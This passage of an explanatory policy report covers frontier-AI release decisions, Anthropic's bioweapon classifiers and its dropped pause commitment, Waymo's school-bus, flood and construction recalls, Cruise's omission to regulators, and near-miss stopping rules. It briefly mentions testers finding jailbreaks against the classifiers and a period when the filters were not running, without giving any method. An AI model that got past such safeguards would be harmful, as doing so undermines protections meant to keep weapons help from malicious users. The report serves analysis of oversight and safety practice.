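| Release with ordinary safeguards | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 5 | 90 |
| No release | 50 | 50 |

Under maximin, a developer would choose no release, because its worst loss is only 50. Anthropic and OpenAI instead chose to release with stronger safeguards. That choice fits minimax regret better, because its largest regret is 40, compared with 50 for no release and 950 for ordinary safeguards. It also has the lowest expected loss if the chance of serious help is between about 0.5% and 53%, a range wide enough that the two companies did not need a precise probability.

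However, the result depends heavily on the figure of 90, which assumes that the stronger safeguards prevent most of the harm. If the loss with those safeguards were 500 instead, minimax regret would favour no release, and so would expected loss once the chance of serious help passed about 9%. A developer that releases a model it cannot show to be safe is therefore relying on its safeguards, and has to judge how well its classifiers work instead of whether the model is dangerous.

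The evidence on the classifiers is mixed. Before the 2025 release, testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had found remedies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) later reported a more basic failure: from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out a malicious applicant.

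Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, but it concluded that other, similar gaps were more likely than it had thought. Testing how well a classifier recognises dangerous requests would not have revealed that somebody had switched it off.

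### A commitment to pause, and its removal

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, also committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside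 review of those reports. The company had revised the policy four more times by July.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as abandoning earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, says that the specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

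The company's argument is reasonable for a single developer whose pause would change nothing, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, the least careful one still sets the pace. A promise that lapses under competition also does little to protect the public, since competition is the main reason to want one. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would do so publicly and only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

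Anthropic has since slowed down without any rule requiring it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases is more directly relevant to weapons, because release depends on the quality of the filters, but the company decides when they are good enough.

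### What the law adds

Voluntary frameworks have become a model for legislation, as GovAI notes. Three American states now have laws for the largest developers.

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
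| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of that revenue. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, but they mostly let it choose its own thresholds. The audits in Illinois could matter more, because an outsider would check whether the company had done what it promised. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed going further, with required tests for catastrophic risks and a government agency that could act on the results. Such a binding rule would also weaken the argument that careful companies only fall behind their competitors.

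### Developers as their own judges

A company that sets a threshold, tests its own model and interprets the results can change the conclusion at each stage. Anthropic's current CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its higher CB-2 threshold concerns help with new ones. The Next Web reports that the higher threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepted that its models might give such actors significant help, but judged that they did not meet the threshold as reworded.

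The company has also become less inclined to move a model up a level because of uncertainty alone. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It judged that the successor, Mythos 5.1, also fell short, "with some uncertainty". In May 2025, similar uncertainty had been enough for Anthropic to move Claude Opus 4 up a level. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the company treats both newer models as having reached CB-1, keeps strong biological filters on the public version, and limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. But outsiders have no fixed rule for checking Anthropic's judgment.

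In Anthropic's defence, much of the evidence against it comes from its own publications. It disclosed the gap in its filters and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also published criticisms of its August report written by one of its own models. These disclosures tell outsiders more than they would otherwise know, but Anthropic's own model is not an independent auditor. The trust that oversees the company can demand an outside review of the reports but had not done so by August. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends that it request one next time.

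### The cost to legitimate science

Filters strict enough to stop a careful attacker also stop doctors, students and researchers, because a question about growing a pathogen could come from someone making a vaccine. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the system passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as the quickest way to release the model for everything else. The alternative was to hold it back for weeks or months while researchers improved the filters. In August the company retrained the filters with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its tests they sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or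 drug development.

The defence is persuasive for a restriction that lasts a few weeks, but less so for one that lasts years. People also die when a treatment arrives late, and nobody has estimated how many. Giving vetted researchers access reduces this harm, provided the vetting does not favour large institutions over small laboratories and poorer countries.

### When a safeguard could come off

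In 2025 Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Evidence for that conclusion would be expensive. Suppose the company ran a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues to show that a model less than doubles a novice's chance of success. If 6% of novices succeed without the model and it gives no help, the trial would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes a doubling. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77 in each group. The model would probably be out of date by the time the larger trial finished, and its successor would need a trial too.

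The absence of attacks after a model's release would not be enough either, because it could mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried, or that the model was never much help to attackers.

A developer could also argue that its safeguards no longer matter because people can get equal help from a model that has none. Removing them might then add little danger, but the total danger would already have grown, and each developer could use another's model to justify removing its own safeguards. A better reason to remove them would be a barrier elsewhere, such as reliable checks by the suppliers of dangerous materials, if independent testers had tried and failed to get past it.

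The change to Fable 5 offers a more practical approach because Anthropic did not have to show that the model was harmless. The company identified questions that the filter had blocked unnecessarily, retrained the filter to allow them, and checked that the retrained filter would still generally catch dangerous ones. A developer can repeat this as its filters become more precise, without first proving that the model is below any threshold. To make the process trustworthy, the developer would have to write down before each change how many dangerous requests the new filter may miss, and let someone outside the company run the test.

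## How operating experience should change the decision

A company that starts using a system before anyone can estimate its risk should expect to revise its decision as it gains experience. It will learn little if it records only the bad events. Suppose its robots met people 4,000 times in March, with four near misses, and 16,000 times in April, with eight. The rate of near misses halved, but a company that recorded only the near misses would see them double and might conclude that the robots were getting worse.

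### What to record

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has written a good list of what to record. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses. It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the exposure. For each incident, it asked for the time, the place, the exact software version, when the car requested remote help, and whether anyone issued a citation. It also asked how Waymo had found out about the incidents, whether it took any cars off the road, and what it did before letting them return.

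A similar record for the warehouse could look like this.

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Each encounter between a person and a moving robot | Turns counts into rates |
| Near misses | A robot passes within half a metre of someone at more than 0.3 metres a second | Shows danger before an injury |
| Broken rules | A robot enters a closed aisle while nobody is there | Shows that a protection failed, even if luck prevented harm |
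| Software version | The version on that robot at that moment | Separates the effect of an update from the older record |
| Conditions | Lighting, floor, load, crowding, clothing | Helps engineers find the trigger |
| Response | Who halted the robots, what changed, and what happened next | Shows whether fixes work |

The company needs to define near misses in terms a sensor can check, because staff tire of reporting events that nobody acts on, and the count then falls although the floor is no safer. The sensor needs to be a scanner or camera separate from the controller, since a controller that fails to detect a worker cannot log how close the machine came.

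### Why injuries come too late as a warning

Suppose that one near miss in 200 leads to a serious injury, and that the shared aisle normally has one near miss a week. A serious injury then happens about once every 200 weeks. If an update triples the near misses, the average wait falls to 67 weeks. A company that counts only serious injuries would see no sign of the change until the first injury, after about 200 near misses on average. Even then it could not be sure that the update had raised the risk, because the old software would have had a 28% chance of causing at least one serious injury in 67 weeks.

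Near misses are an unreliable guide to severe events, but a sharp rise in them is still a good reason to stop and investigate.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the feature and the new software together could produce a new fault, in which a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

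The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's own monitoring found it, and nobody had issued a citation. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the Atlanta car. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries. NHTSA reasoned that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. This is a sensible use of exposure, because when an organisation has reliable information about only one event, the size of the fleet suggests how many others it may have missed.

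Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it told the school district in Austin, Texas, that updates were in place. Austin ISD's reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), is dated 20 November. By then the district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m.

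Writing as head of NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had complied, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) reports that the district's police chief said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

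The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

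The November software change concerned cars being wrongly classified as blocking a bus. In January the car stopped, but a person gave it the wrong answer, so the same dangerous behaviour had a different cause. The January incident also happened during hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall's remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

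NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the software fix is impossible to interpret without knowing the exposure before and after it. Suppose that NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 in the following year, which had about 36 weeks of school. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.8 a week. Outsiders cannot make this calculation because the real totals are confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

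The Austin figures are public but too small to show whether the fix worked. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January, five more than in the district's letter. Those five happened over roughly five weeks of school, leaving out holidays. If the fix had done nothing and the old rate of 1.5 a week had continued, the chance of five or fewer would have been about 24%. The old rate is uncertain because it includes weeks before the faulty release was in wide use. If all 19 of the earlier violations happened after mid-September, the rate was about two a week, and the chance of five or fewer falls to 7%. Knowing which software each car was running would remove some of this doubt and show how many of the five violations after Waymo's letter involved cars that had not yet received the fix.

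Waymo says it has had no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and the first known incident did not lead to a citation. The best evidence would be how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and how many times they passed it, for each version of the software. NHTSA asked for most of this data in December 2025.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

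On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but it kept going, and the floodwater swept it into a creek. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows a much faster response than in the school bus case. The company restricted its cars the same day with weather limits and map changes, and four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

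In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim measure before Waymo had a final remedy, and told the company to file an amended report describing that remedy.

The restrictions failed within a month. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo then stopped service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. According to Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides pauses Atlanta service* (2026), the roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning, and Waymo used such warnings to prepare its fleet. A restriction that depends on a forecast is an active safeguard, and it can miss the danger just as a scanner can miss a worker. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's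 *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that only one car needed recovery, though the storm held up "a handful" of others.

The problem with construction zones also returned after a first response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again. On 8 June, before it had a remedy in place, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In an amended filing, Waymo reported that it began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

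Five cars made the same mistake on one day and seven made it on another. This was a fleet-wide failure, and by chance nobody was in the way.

Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that after the first event in April, a company that put safety first would have urgently started investigating and been ready to take the cars out of service. Koopman points out that in all three cases Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. This criticism seems right about the school buses and the construction zones. Koopman's complaint that the recalls came only after several events and prominent news stories fits the floods less well, since Waymo's filing lists a single event and the company decided on a recall within four days.

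### Comparing the responses

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in Waymo's filing | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First restriction on driving | None in the recall filing | The same day | After meetings that began on 20 April |
| Software remedy | 5 to 17 November 2025 | In development when Waymo filed | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
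| After the first response | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified | A car stuck in Atlanta | Seven cars in one day |

In each case, a dangerous behaviour that testing had missed appeared in ordinary service. Waymo had to judge, before anyone was hurt, how severe the harm could be, and decide whether to narrow the operating limits while engineers worked on a fix. The fix then needed its own evidence, like any other update.

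The flood restrictions disrupted little service because heavy rain is rare, and a car in a creek clearly showed how bad the outcome could be. The Austin district wanted restrictions for more than eight hours of every school day, and a car that passes a school bus leaves no damage as evidence of the danger. But the worst outcome, a car running over a child, was easy to foresee without waiting for an injury.

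A full halt could also have led to injuries, because people would have used other cars. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers. If they drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the disputed hours, and human drivers replaced all of those miles, the halt would have added about one serious crash every 100 weeks. In that time, at 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would have illegally passed about 150 buses. The halt would have reduced serious harm overall only if more than about one in 150 of those violations would have ended in a serious injury. Nobody knows whether the rate is that high, because by the 3/n rule, 24 violations without an injury are consistent with a chance of up to one in eight.

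This is a better argument for keeping the cars running than the lack of collisions, but it doesn't justify changing nothing. Waymo handled floods by avoiding particular places at particular times. It could also have kept its cars off the streets where buses pick up children during pickup hours, which would have reduced driving by far less than a full halt. The children had not agreed to the risk, and the restriction would have been easy to reverse. If there were good practical reasons against it, the company should have given them to the district.

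### A rule for stopping

Near misses go up and down by chance, so the company needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. One option is a running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum or CUSUM. The score starts at 0. Each week, the company adds that week's number of near misses and subtracts 2. If the result is below 0, the score goes back to 0. If the score reaches 3, the company stops the robots.

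For example, weeks with 1, 0, 3, 2 and 4 near misses give scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the robots stop after the fifth week. The rule subtracts 2 because 2 is halfway between the normal rate of one a week and the tripled rate that the company most wants to detect.

The plan for the shared aisle used a simpler trigger, three near misses in one week. The table compares the two triggers, assuming that near misses are independent and the score starts at 0.

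| True average of near misses a week | Average wait until the running score stops the robots | Average wait for three in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 152 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 3.4 weeks | 1.7 weeks |

Any stop while near misses are at their normal rate is a false alarm. In a year of 50 working weeks, the running score has about a 28% chance of causing one, while the simpler trigger is almost certain to. But the running score takes 3.4 weeks to detect a tripling of the rate, and the simpler trigger takes half as long. In those 3.4 weeks, the aisle has about ten near misses, and there is about a 5% chance that somebody is seriously injured. The simpler trigger halves that chance.

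The company could reasonably use the simpler trigger for the first month or two in the aisle, when it knows least, and then switch to the running score. It should write down the date of the switch in advance. If it kept the simpler trigger for years, staff might start treating every alarm as false.

The company should also adjust the amount it subtracts each week in proportion to the number of encounters. If a holiday cuts encounters in the aisle from the usual 1,600 a week to 800, it should subtract 1 that week instead of 2. Otherwise a quiet week could hide a real rise in the rate per encounter.

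The running score would have reacted too slowly on the Phoenix freeways, where five cars failed in one day. The company therefore needs a second rule for faults that robots may share. If two robots make the same dangerous mistake on the same day, all twenty stop. The plan's trigger for a single forceful contact still applies, whatever the score.

### A rule for restarting

A newly installed fix from the supplier is a poor reason to restart, because it has no record yet. Suppose an update tripled the rate of near misses. The company could test the corrected version around dummies for 6,400 encounters, as many as the aisle has in four weeks. It should expect about 12 near misses if the fix did nothing and 4 if it restored the normal rate. If the company restarts only when the test produces six or fewer near misses, a fix that did nothing has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that restored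 the normal rate has about an 11% chance of failing. Twenty robots could complete the test in 64 hours.

The test works only if near misses happen about as often with the dummies as with staff, and if the encounters include the conditions in which the fault appeared. It should also cover the people who help run the system. In Austin, a test of the car's software alone would not have shown how often a remote assistant gives the wrong answer.

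Waymo's construction-zone filing gives the date its cars began returning to freeways, but no test result they had to achieve first. Publishing such a standard beforehand would let outsiders judge the restart on evidence instead of trust.

### What Cruise left out

The robotaxi company Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, shows what can happen when regulators are not given all the facts. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a crash, just as locking a robot's brakes usually is, but nobody had made sure that the car would stay still if a person was underneath.

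Regulators most needed to know about the dragging, because every car with the same software might do it again. Cruise's staff met officials the next day and tried to show them the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Lawyers hired by Cruise found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive the regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

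California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because state officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and it recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to a California regulator and a criminal fine of $500,000.

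These penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only cause. But Cruise had lost a year of driverless operation while Waymo kept expanding. Correcting the car's behaviour with a software update could not restore officials' trust in what the company told them.

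Waymo's filings are more open than Cruise's early reports were. They list the dates and numbers of events, including one that only Waymo's own monitoring had found, and critics such as Koopman rely on them.

### Why firms drift from their own triggers

Halting a system costs money immediately, but nobody can identify the injury it prevented. Managers may also take each harmless event, such as passing a bus without a collision, as proof that the danger is small.

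The strongest argument for continuing to operate is that a fix is coming. Engineers are often right about this, so the argument is hard to resist even when they are wrong. Managers can also redefine which incidents count. They could call the January incident in Austin a human error and exclude it from the count of software faults, although the children at the bus stop faced the same danger. A trigger should therefore be based on what the machine did, whatever the cause.

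A written trigger is also weak if the people who would lose money by obeying it can waive it. The Austin district saw the danger most clearly, through cameras on its own buses, but could only ask Waymo to stop. California could withdraw Cruise's permits and did so within about three weeks of the crash. Under the warehouse's plan, the safety manager and a staff representative decide together on restarts. This protects people only if the site manager cannot dismiss either of them for refusing.

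### Reporting incidents to others

Outsiders can act only on incidents they know about. US robotaxi operators must report crashes to NHTSA, but a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone may fall outside that rule, and the agency learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. NHTSA can demand much more information once it opens an investigation. A company that does not answer promptly and fully risks penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. It would be better to require operators to report serious rule violations, along with exposure data, before an investigation begins.

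Reporting rules for workplace robots have a similar gap. British employers must report deaths, certain serious injuries, and injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days. They must also report some dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as the collapse of lifting equipment, but the list of these events does not include a robot arm swinging past someone's head.

The warehouse can fill part of this gap with a contract that requires the supplier to collect near-miss and exposure data from every customer, and to tell all of them within a day when any site halts its robots for a suspected software fault. Pooling the counts also makes a test much faster. Suppose ten sites like this one normally have ten near misses a week between them, and the supplier stops every robot if there are 20 or more in a week. A false alarm would happen about once in 290 weeks. If an update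 doubled the rate everywhere, this rule would detect it in about two weeks on average, compared with nine for the running score at a single site. The supplier sends updates every few weeks, so after nine weeks it would probably have already replaced the version that caused the problem.
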